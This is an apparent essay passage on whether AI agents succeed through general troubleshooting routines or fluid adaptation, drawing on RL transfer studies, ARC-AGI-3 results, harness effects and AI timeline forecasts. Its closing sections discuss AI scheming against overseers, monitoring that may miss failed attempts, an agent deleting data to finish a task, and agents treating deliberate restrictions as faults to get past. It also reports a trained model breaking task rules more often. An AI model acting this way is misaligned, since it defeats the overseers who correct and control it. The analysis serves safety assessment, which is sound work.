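A later experiment from the same company left out the imitation stage. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained copies of a model, each on one of five datasets. Training on questions about PDF documents carried over to AutomationBench, a test of office automation with tools that copy had not practised using. Its score rose by 8.0 points, but it broke at least one of the task's rules in 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7%. A copy trained on tool use gained 12.7 points and broke rules less often.

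Some of the other gains mostly disappeared after a small change to the model's tools or harness. Training on charts added 11.2 points on a chart-reading test when the model could use the same tools as in training, but only 0.2 points without them. Training on coding added 6.3 points on a set of command-line tasks in a harness used in training, but only 1.6 points, which could be chance, in another harness.

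Yet *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) reports a gain of 14.6 points on the same command-line tasks in that second harness, which the training had not used either. The researchers trained a much larger model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks. After training, the model also completed 5 of 20 very long projects in a third harness, up from 1. The larger model or the larger set of tasks may explain the difference. The 14.6-point gain is also less certain than it looks, because the "before" score came from a public leaderboard rather than the researchers' own runs.

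These larger models often gained more from training in other environments than did the small agents that Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues studied. But none of the experiments on the larger models was designed to test the effect of the number of environments, as Zeng and colleagues' work on reasoning problems was, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to variety.

### Patel's objection

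If varied training does teach general skills, it is odd that AI companies still buy environments for particular programs. Dwarkesh Patel made this objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. People don't need a special training phase to rehearse every piece of software they might one day use. Either models will soon be able to learn on the job, which makes it pointless to build in these skills beforehand, or they won't, and then human-level AI is not close. (Patel's forecasts have become much shorter since.)

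Patel illustrates this with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a standard problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. But every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and jobs are full of small tasks like this one. Human workers are valuable because they can do these tasks without anyone having to build a training process for each one.

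One answer is that teaching a skill once and sharing it among all copies of a model is more efficient than having every copy learn it on the job. Patel accepts this for browsers and command lines, but thinks most jobs depend on company-specific knowledge that central training can't provide.

A reader commenting under the essay gives a better answer. With enough diverse environments, training might produce agency in the way pretraining produced common sense. The resulting agent could work out a new situation as it went, keeping notes in files. On this view, developers buy spreadsheet environments to teach more than spreadsheets, just as they included recipes in GPT-3's training text to teach more than cooking. Amodei gave much the same reason for Anthropic's varied training.

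If this is right, heavy spending on environments is weak evidence about whether models generalise, because companies would buy many environments in either case. Which environments they buy would be better evidence. A company that only wants coverage should copy the programs its customers use most, while one that hopes for general learning should also buy strange environments with hidden rules that no customer will ever need.

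The objection also weakens the argument from routines less than it weakens hopes of human-like learning. An agent can succeed with routines, without learning as people do, as long as its obstacles come with usable information. The macrophage example is hard for such an agent because its obstacles often lack that information. No error message appears when the agent misjudges a dot, and there may be no manual for one laboratory's slides. The agent would have to learn from a few corrections by the biologist, and practice in other software may not prepare it for that.

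### An experiment that would tell them apart

Testing on randomly held-out environments can't distinguish coverage from generalisation, because either would raise scores. The tester also needs to know how closely each test environment resembles the training environments. One practical way to measure this is to train a separate copy of the model in each training environment and record how much each copy improves in the test environment. Xi and colleagues recorded this kind of transfer between pairs of environments for a set of five.

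The next step is to train more copies of the model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total number of rollouts. This set should exclude any environment that raises the test score much on its own, say by more than 2 points. If training on all 1,000 together still raises the score by only 2 or 3 points, the earlier gains from variety probably came from the excluded environments. If it raises the score by 20, the model has learned something from the variety that it didn't learn from any single environment.

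As controls, all copies should first learn the command format, since that alone can raise a score, and a comparison model should get the same number of rollouts in a single environment. *Agent World Model* (2026) uses similar controls for a different question. It compares training in environments that run as real programs with training in environments that GPT-5 simulates, using the same tasks and tools for both.

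The test environments should also have hidden rules and allow several trials, as AdA's did. A model that has only learned better routines might start with a higher score but not improve, while one that has learned to learn should improve from trial to trial and recover if the tester changes the rule halfway through.

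## Unfamiliar games with no instructions

The argument's fourth premise is that an agent can carry out troubleshooting routines while forming few new abstractions. Ordinary software is an easy test of this, because its messages and manuals contain abstractions that people have already made. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, offers no such help. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, wants to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, so it designed the games to make stored knowledge as useless as possible.

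### What the player sees and how the scoring works

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes a small studio that made every game by hand. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The designers assumed only knowledge they expect anyone to have, such as that objects can collide, shapes can be symmetrical and some things pursue goals. An AI player's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but do not explain what counts as winning.

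Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 for a yearly competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

Most of the seven routines are useless here. The agent has no error message to read and nothing to look up, and repeating a failed action from the same position always fails again, because the games involve no chance. It can still change one thing at a time and test hypotheses, but it has to come up with the hypotheses itself, including one about the goal.

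The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions with a typical person's:

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An agent that needs fewer actions than people can earn a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so an agent that finishes only the first two of six levels, at human speed, scores 3/21, or 14%. The score counts only actions in the game, so the agent can think for as long as it likes, but an agent that tries everything scores close to zero even if it eventually wins.

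A score of 100% is harder to reach than the phrase "human level" suggests. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who played the games for the first time at a test centre in San Francisco. Every game was finished by at least two people, but on the public games, people finished in only 145 of 342 recorded attempts (42%). The human figure for each level is the median among those who completed it, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48%.

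### One game, level by level

In the public game ls20, the player moves a block around a maze while carrying a symbol. To finish a level, the player must reach the goal with a symbol that matches the one shown there. A player who presses keys at random finishes the first level about once in 355 tries.

Nothing in the game explains any of this. A few key presses are enough to learn how to move, and it is also easy to see that touching a certain marker rotates the symbol. It is harder to connect the rotation with the goal and conclude that the symbols have to match.

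*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the later levels of ls20. In level 2, the player has limited energy and can refill it at certain stations, but each station works only once. One of the paper's agents assumed that the stations were reusable. It carried on for 42 actions after the first unexpected result, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Another agent expected the symbol to stay orange in level 3, where a new kind of marker turned it blue. In level 5, the rotation marker moves, so the player also has to time its contact with the marker. Six of the 13 people who tried ls20 finished all seven levels.

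Each of these rules is small and has an effect the player can see immediately, so experimenting gives clear feedback. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study in which people thought aloud as they played, notes that many rules in these games cause local, visible changes. It also found that both people and language models guess some rules before triggering them, by analogy with familiar things. A player who thinks of the symbol in ls20 as a key and the goal as a lock already mostly understands how they work.

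### From under 1% to 100%

In March 2026 the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on the 55 hidden games for commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%, although both had solved most of Sharma and colleagues' problems in unfamiliar programming languages. For a few months, then, the best agents looked consistent with the argument from routines. They were very good at overcoming obstacles that produced feedback, but apparently very bad at working out an unfamiliar situation for themselves.

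ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examined 160 replays to see where the models went wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was to notice an effect without working out how to use it. In cd82, the player has to reproduce a painted pattern. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key rotated a container and another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it, and it scored zero.

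Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Models likened other games to Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and wasted actions testing for features that weren't there.

A model could win a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

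In all three examples, the agent explored enough to learn something but then formed the wrong rule or no rule. This weakened the fourth premise because it suggested that exploring and testing are of little use to an agent that cannot form abstractions.

Scores then rose to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol in early July and 30.2% with Claude Opus 5 two weeks later. OpenAI investigated Sol's low score and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

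OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use. One keeps earlier reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of one game, where no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but Chollet largely accepted its argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he thinks general settings are fair if every customer can use them, and objects only to harnesses built for the test.

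The foundation now tests models both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. In one of the runs with these features, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra was still much more expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or about $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted.

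Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November, along with Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Smaller or cheaper models are far behind, with Grok 4.7 at 10.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's harder set of static puzzles, but 2.6% on the games. Evidently, a model can be good at finding a rule in a few given examples without being able to collect the examples itself.

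The foundation announced its yearly results on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the choice of harness still made a large difference. These are the best scores for four models on the hidden games:

| Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
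| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the competition, where entries have to run offline on limited hardware, the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%.

### How much was memory, and how much was method?

This rise has at least three possible explanations. The models may now adapt fluidly, they may be following a hypothesis-testing routine that had lacked only a working memory, or their developers may have trained them on similar games.

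The gap between the two harnesses shows that memory was a large part of the problem. OpenAI's memory features contain nothing about the games, so the improvement can't have come from instructions on how to play. The features also made more difference than extra thinking did. Astra scored 96.7% with them at its lowest reasoning setting and 62.7% without them at its highest.

The gap shows that the scores from the spring, and at least in part the failures in the replays, understated what the models could do. It doesn't distinguish the routine explanation from fluid adaptation, because both need memory. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly at these games.

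Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. With very similar features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games in July, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden games in September. The model itself must have improved a lot or been much better prepared.

A good method can also make up for a weaker model. Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, makes the model write its theory of the game as a program. The harness replays every past action through the program and reports where the predictions were wrong. The model can then search for a plan inside the program without taking any actions in the game. When the agent carries out the plan, the harness stops it as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

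This is a strict version of the hypothesis-testing routine, and it works in any game of this type. On the public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 86.1% with Schema and 45.4% in an ordinary coding harness that let it run code and keep notes. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% in the ordinary harness.

The researchers then removed parts of the method and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The full version scored 72.9%. Writing the theory in ordinary prose instead of code lowered this to 58.8%. The largest drop, to 52.4%, came from letting the agent carry on after a wrong prediction. In that version, the agent took 58% of its actions after the game had already contradicted the theory behind the current plan. Many of the agents that failed on Terminal-Bench had the same weakness.

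Stronger models seem to need less of this discipline from their instructions. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four sets of instructions for the same coding agent. One required only a written description of the game, and the most demanding required a program that reproduced everything the agent had seen. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the most demanding version always scored highest, but switching to a better model or allowing more reasoning often mattered more than the instructions. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the agent that had to keep only a written description, but could still write small programs, also finished every public level and used 41% fewer actions than people.

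GPT-5.6 Sol has played the public games in several harnesses, and its results depend heavily on which one it uses. The table also includes a harness from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which adds a memory and a shared model of the game.

| What surrounded GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the 25 public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Earlier reasoning kept, history summarised | 38.3% |
| OpenAI's coding agent, Codex | 62.3% |
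| NVIDIA's harness | 85.1% |
| Schema | 96.7% |
| Rodionov's most demanding instructions | about 99% |

The budgets differed, so small differences mean little. The public games are also the easier ones, and anyone building a harness can study them first. For example, the foundation's technical report describes a harness that researchers built with three public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game but left it at 0% on another.

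*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that played games its designer could not study. The agent runs an openly available model, tests its guesses with short series of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Frieder attributes this score to many complementary choices rather than any one of them, so it can't be credited to the file-keeping alone.

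These results are good evidence that a model performs much better with a general method for testing hypotheses and somewhere to store the results, but much weaker evidence that the method replaces fluid adaptation. "Write down your theory, check it, and stop when it fails" fits any game, but it doesn't contain the idea that the symbol in ls20 has to match the goal. The model has to form that idea from its own observations after a few actions, and the idea has to hold in later levels. That is fluid adaptation, even if each rule is simple and an analogy with keys and locks helps. The routine makes the agent's abstractions more reliable but doesn't supply them, so the fourth premise seems false for these games.

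### Had the models practised on similar games?

The foundation believes that training undermined its two earlier tests. Its technical report describes how a developer could undermine a test this way, deliberately or not. A model invents new puzzles of the same type, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, few test puzzles look new to the model. Companies could have done something similar with the games once their format was public.

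Zeng and colleagues note that no model whose training data ended before the games came out has scored above 30% in the official harness. This is consistent with the idea that exposure to the games in training helped later models, but the earlier models would probably be weaker anyway because they are older.

A private set of puzzle games called Witness provides some more direct evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thought training on games of the same genre would produce this pattern.

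Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the result on a single unusual game could be a fluke, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness more generally, though by much less. Two games are too few to draw a conclusion from.

Training on similar games would have had to cover a wide range, because the studio avoided existing video games and also compared its own games with each other. It considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions. Astra and its successors got their scores on hidden games chosen to differ from the public ones. A model that had only memorised solutions to similar games would probably fail many of these, or at least waste actions on them.

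Games in a different format are a better check. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, consists of text games with hidden rules. In one game, the agent asks whether strings of its choice satisfy a secret rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. The strongest model tested won 71.4% of all the games, but only 40% of those in the two hardest of seven tiers. Every game was solved by at least one person on the first attempt.

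Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public DiG-bench games. In a basic harness, it won 11 at medium reasoning effort, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. With Schema, it won 19, 20 and 21 at the same effort levels. Astra can therefore discover hidden rules outside coloured grids too. Extra thinking helped much more here than on ARC-AGI-3 with memory features. Astra may have had more practice with games like those in ARC-AGI-3, or the DiG-bench rules may be harder to find.

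Practice on similar games would not rule out fluid adaptation. DeepMind's AdA learned through practice to discover new rules of a familiar kind, and a language model that practised on thousands of invented puzzle games might learn to do the same. It would still have to work out each new game as it played, but its skill might not extend to situations with different kinds of rules. This seems the most plausible combination of the explanations, although nobody outside the companies can check how much practice the models had.

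### Astra's notes and simulators

During the games, Astra recorded what it had learned in a compressed notation of its own. ARC Prize gives examples from s5i5, a game with parts that extend and retract. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a three-step plan for the parts coloured 8 and 10. Another lists where to click on the grid to rotate or lengthen each part.

The notation fits adaptation and a learned routine equally well. Astra had to identify the parts and controls before it could name them, but a model could easily have learned in training to keep short notes, and most of the published examples record positions and plans rather than newly discovered rules. The notes are also weak evidence of whether Astra had practised, since a practised player would write much the same thing.

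The simulators Astra wrote in a separate test, where it could run code, are more informative. It wrote a small set of programs for each game. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program that found routes. It then added one for combat rules, one for patrol movements, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. An agent that only tried things until something worked would not need a simulator. A working simulator has to predict positions the agent has never been in, so it contains abstractions in the full sense.

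But writing a simulator is also a routine, and a widely useful one. The names of the programs suggest that Astra already had the concepts of combat and patrols, presumably from descriptions of other games, and had to find out how these particular guards moved. That took more than looking something up, but it didn't require inventing a concept. The human testers had no code or scratch pad, so their results can't be compared with Astra's on this test.

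### Rules that never vary

When the foundation announced Astra's result, it cautioned that the games have a tightly bounded format, with deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. It says they do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence.

The games' determinism makes hypothesis testing far easier. If the same action in the same position always has the same result, one wrong prediction disproves the theory. *Tycho* (2026), another system for playing these games, explicitly treats each game as a deterministic machine that the agent identifies by experiment. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a similar system and says it would need significant changes to handle chance or continuous quantities.

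Suppose an agent has a correct theory of a noisy system, but one in 20 of its predictions fails by chance. It would complete a 30-step plan without a surprise only 21% of the time. If it stopped to revise its theory at every surprise, as Schema does, it would spend most of its time repairing a theory that was already correct. If it ignored surprises, it would miss real errors. It would have to repeat observations and judge how much evidence was enough to revise the theory, as scientists do, and the games don't test that.

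The games also always have a solution and signal when a level is complete. Semmelweis, by contrast, could not know that there was a single removable cause, and he had to wait for the death rate to change to learn whether he had succeeded.

### Physics puzzles that require experiments

INTERPHYRE, a set of physics puzzles introduced in June 2026, tests experimentation in a world with familiar laws. The agent places a red ball in a two-dimensional scene, and a simulator shows what happens (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026, *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents*). In the catapult level, the red ball has to fall on one arm of a catapult and fling a green ball to a target. Every model has learned how a lever works, but the agent still has to run trials because a tiny change in where the red ball falls can send the green ball somewhere completely different.

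Without experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved none of the puzzles in the two hardest levels. When it could experiment but had to start each puzzle from scratch, it solved 11% in the catapult level and 20% in the other. The researchers then had a language model compare the successes with the failures after each group of attempts and write short records of what to do and which mistakes to avoid. With these records, Sonnet solved 82.7% and 96% of new puzzles in the same levels, and needed far fewer trials.

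In one catapult puzzle, the agent began with the settings recommended in the records, dropping the ball just right of the pivot from a low height. The green ball landed at 4.78, past the target at 3.50. The agent raised the drop point to shorten the throw, and the green ball landed behind the catapult, at −0.92. According to another record, small adjustments will not work after such a jump, and the agent should try the midpoint between the two settings. It did, and the green ball landed at 3.29, close enough to succeed.

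Trying the midpoint is the halving routine, but the records also contain facts about this catapult, for example that drop height mainly controls distance. These facts are abstractions, because a model had to infer them from earlier trials and they held for puzzles it had not yet seen.

Much of the improvement came from remembering past attempts alone. When the agent could look up raw records of earlier attempts, it solved 62.9% of the catapult puzzles. Turning the attempts into short general lessons added another 20 percentage points. Even with the lessons, the agent still needed to experiment. Averaged over the two levels, Sonnet solved 19% of puzzles with the lessons but no trials, 45% if it also reasoned for longer, and 91% when it could run trials.

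Stronger models also benefit. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, solved only 6% and 0% of the puzzles in these two levels on its own, and 100% and 76% with the full method. Chandra and colleagues also found that lessons from easier levels raised Sonnet's success with the catapult from 11% to 44%, about half of what it achieved with lessons from the catapult itself. General principles, such as how the point of contact affects the direction of a push, carried over, but the agent still had to learn the catapult's peculiarities by experimenting with it.

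## What the argument implies for forecasts and for risk

GPT-6 Astra solved few of the catapult puzzles outright, but it solved all of them once it could experiment and keep records. A forecast of its usefulness based on the first result would have been far too low. If the argument from routines holds, forecasts about AI agents in general could be too low for the same reason.

According to the argument from routines, agents will not keep needing people to rescue them. The usual view is that they will, because long projects always involve novel problems, which agents handle poorly. If so, AI research will continue at the speed of its human researchers, and an agent that set out to do serious harm would get stuck.

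Whether they will depends partly on what workers have to learn during a project. One commenter in a forum discussion of AI timelines suggests asking whether a manager could replace the person doing a long task with a smart stranger, who would carry on after a short talk and a look at the notes. An agent that restarts from its own notes is in the stranger's position each time. The commenter expects future models to manage tasks like that, but to keep struggling with tasks where the worker has to absorb many connected, unpublished facts about one company or codebase.

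### Automating AI research first

Ryan Greenblatt thinks that current models make up for weak fluid intelligence with knowledge and heuristics, but does not conclude that powerful AI is far off. In a forum comment that probably dates from around the end of 2025, Greenblatt expected AI to fully automate AI research and development within about five and a half years, with a 25% chance that this would happen in less than two and a half. Greenblatt expected human-level fluid intelligence to come later, probably within eight or nine years. The comment predates this year's big results in mathematics, so Greenblatt's timelines may well be shorter now.

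Another participant objected that this looks circular, because it is unclear how automated researchers that still rely mostly on stored ability would invent the fluid intelligence they lack. Greenblatt replied that a great deal of ordinary research like today's would probably produce it, and that agents could do such research without very high fluid intelligence. But Greenblatt also expected those agents to match somewhat weaker human scientists at adapting over a few months, so the forecast does not depend only on routines.

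A third participant went further, guessing that almost everything people do at work, including AI research, consists of routine mental operations. On this view, progress in AI mostly comes from listing twenty obvious ideas and trying them.

The objector expected human judgement to remain the bottleneck, and progress to be no more than about twice as fast as before. The reasoning is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents do a share f of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole speeds up by a factor of

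1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents do routine work 100 times as fast as people, but the rest of the work goes no faster, the overall speedup depends on how much of research is routine. If half is routine, research goes about twice as fast. If 90% is routine, it goes about nine times as fast, and if 99% is, about fifty times. So even if the weak version of the argument is true of AI research, forecasts depend heavily on how much of the work isn't routine.

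### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back, but in November Patel announced a much shorter forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel writes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

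Mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and this autumn an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

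This is close to the argument from routines, applied to research. Patel thinks it applies even better to AI development than to mathematics, because AI companies mainly want to know whether a training recipe works, whereas mathematicians mainly want to understand things. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Patel thinks persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields would lead to many more such ideas.

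The analogy is weakest where trial and error is expensive. A computer can often check a proof quickly, but a new training method may need a long and costly run to show whether it works at full scale. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* describes a future in which this limits agents that are superb assistants but not senior researchers. Companies would still have to wait for their experiments, agents could only moderately improve the choice of which ones to run, and the result might be a tenfold speed-up spread over years of hard work.

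According to Patel, the evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. That is already near the limit Greenblatt's critic proposed, though progress on well-scoped tasks may be faster than progress in research as a whole. Outsiders also can't check the finding properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

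In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, Patel still holds that models lack some human learning abilities and that this limits how productive they are. Patel also calls it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But Patel has changed position on how much AI research depends on those abilities.

### A longer forecast for different reasons

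Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the essay on replication training and now works at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), an episode of Patel's podcast, he gives up to a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%.

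Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about feedback. Both can imagine a loop in which better AI makes better use of a fixed stock of computing power and data, which in turn produces better AI. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to give much credence to this loop continuing for many rounds. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to automate the whole research process in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would then disappear fairly quickly.

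Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online shop with games of every kind. This forecast does not seem to depend on agents getting stuck in unfamiliar situations, so someone who fully accepted the argument from routines could therefore still agree with it.

### A failed prediction, or half of one

In early 2025 the forum writer Thane Ruthenis made predictions that conflict directly with the argument. Ruthenis expected RL to make language models reliable tools for certain fixed environments and tasks, but expected them to fail just as reliably elsewhere. Ruthenis also predicted that RL would not generalise in any important way beyond fields where answers are easy to check.

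The small agents trained in a single environment fit the first prediction fairly well. Those trained by Xi and colleagues improved far more in the environment they had practised in than in others. Some larger models were brittle too. One, for example, lost almost all of its gain on a chart-reading test when it no longer had the tools it had trained with.

The word "reliably" in the prediction now looks wrong for the strongest models. Several of them have finished nearly all of the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, and the best coding agents have coped with esoteric programming languages. Ruthenis could answer that the companies had trained on similar tasks. To defend the prediction that way, someone would have to name in advance an environment the companies have not trained for and show that the best agents fail there.

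The prediction about checking has held up better. Results in games, proofs and programs can be checked clearly, and Patel concedes that even in mathematics, progress has been greatest in the parts that are easiest to verify. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos 5, then a new Anthropic model, solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information (METR, 2026). A single task proves little, but these are the kind of mistakes Ruthenis had in mind.

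### Does weak adaptation make AI safer?

*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* argues that weak fluid intelligence would be great news for safety while it lasted. Slower AI progress would give people more time. The post also suggests that successful scheming, in which an AI hides its aims from its overseers and works against them, may need very good general reasoning. However, the author gives only about a 20% chance that the weakness will seriously slow AI progress.

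This second reason still holds even if routines are enough for ordinary work. An agent fixing a program can make many wrong attempts, but an agent acting against its overseers might be caught at the first. It would also face a situation with no manual and no safe way to practise. So weak adaptation may protect people from agents' secret plans much better than from job loss.

But the protection depends on somebody noticing the failed attempts. It also doesn't prevent harm that needs no secrecy, such as an agent deleting data while trying to finish its task.

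A commenter on the post argues that the weakness could make AI more dangerous in the end. Much AI safety research is done on language models, in the hope that the findings will apply to later systems. The commenter notes that Google DeepMind's approach to safety assumes that general capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps. If language models stall because they learn inefficiently, companies have a strong reason to look for a different design that needs less data and energy. Once one of them finds it, capabilities could jump, and the safety methods built for language models might not work on the new system. The post concedes much of this.

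The reply is persuasive about what could happen but less so about what would trigger it, because language models have not stalled. If routines do get agents past most obstacles, companies can keep making money from the present design and have less reason to abandon it. But they would also have many capable agents to help search for a better one. Kokotajlo forecasts a similar jump without a stall, in which automated research removes the weakness. In either case, people relying on the weakness might get little warning that it was about to end.

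### Safety judgements that rest on limited ability

The question matters in practice because at least one prominent assessment relies on what models cannot do. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic judged that its models' misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that conflict with what people intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. In October, METR published a review of that judgement by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

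Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters for the argument about secret plans because a failed attempt can serve as a warning only if monitoring detects it.

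An assessment of this kind should identify which obstacles the models cannot overcome. Two models might both fail at a three-week project, one because the software around it deletes its earlier reasoning and the other because it does not notice when its results are wrong. A change of settings might quickly fix the first model, much as memory features helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The second model's limit may last longer, but it protects only against harmful projects that an unnoticed error would ruin.

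The assessor would therefore need to test each kind of obstacle separately, with the best available harness, and ask whether a dangerous project would have to involve it. Because failures compound over a long project, a modest improvement on one kind of obstacle could make a hopeless plan feasible. An overall score on software tasks would not show which improvement to watch for.

In June, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 and found that it made poor choices in open-ended research and occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. These weaknesses are useful to know about, but misreading subtle instructions does not obviously make a model less dangerous. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could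 do, so its judgement about automating research also relied on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

Any such list would soon be out of date. One limitation Anthropic acknowledges in its report is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and the best ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost zero to perfect within eight months. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it.

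### Faults and deliberate restrictions

A routine for getting past obstacles does not by itself distinguish a fault from a deliberate restriction, since both stop the agent's plan from working. A person who finds a door shut usually has some idea whether it is stuck or locked, and whose door it is. This is knowledge about what the owner wants, which may not be apparent from the door itself.

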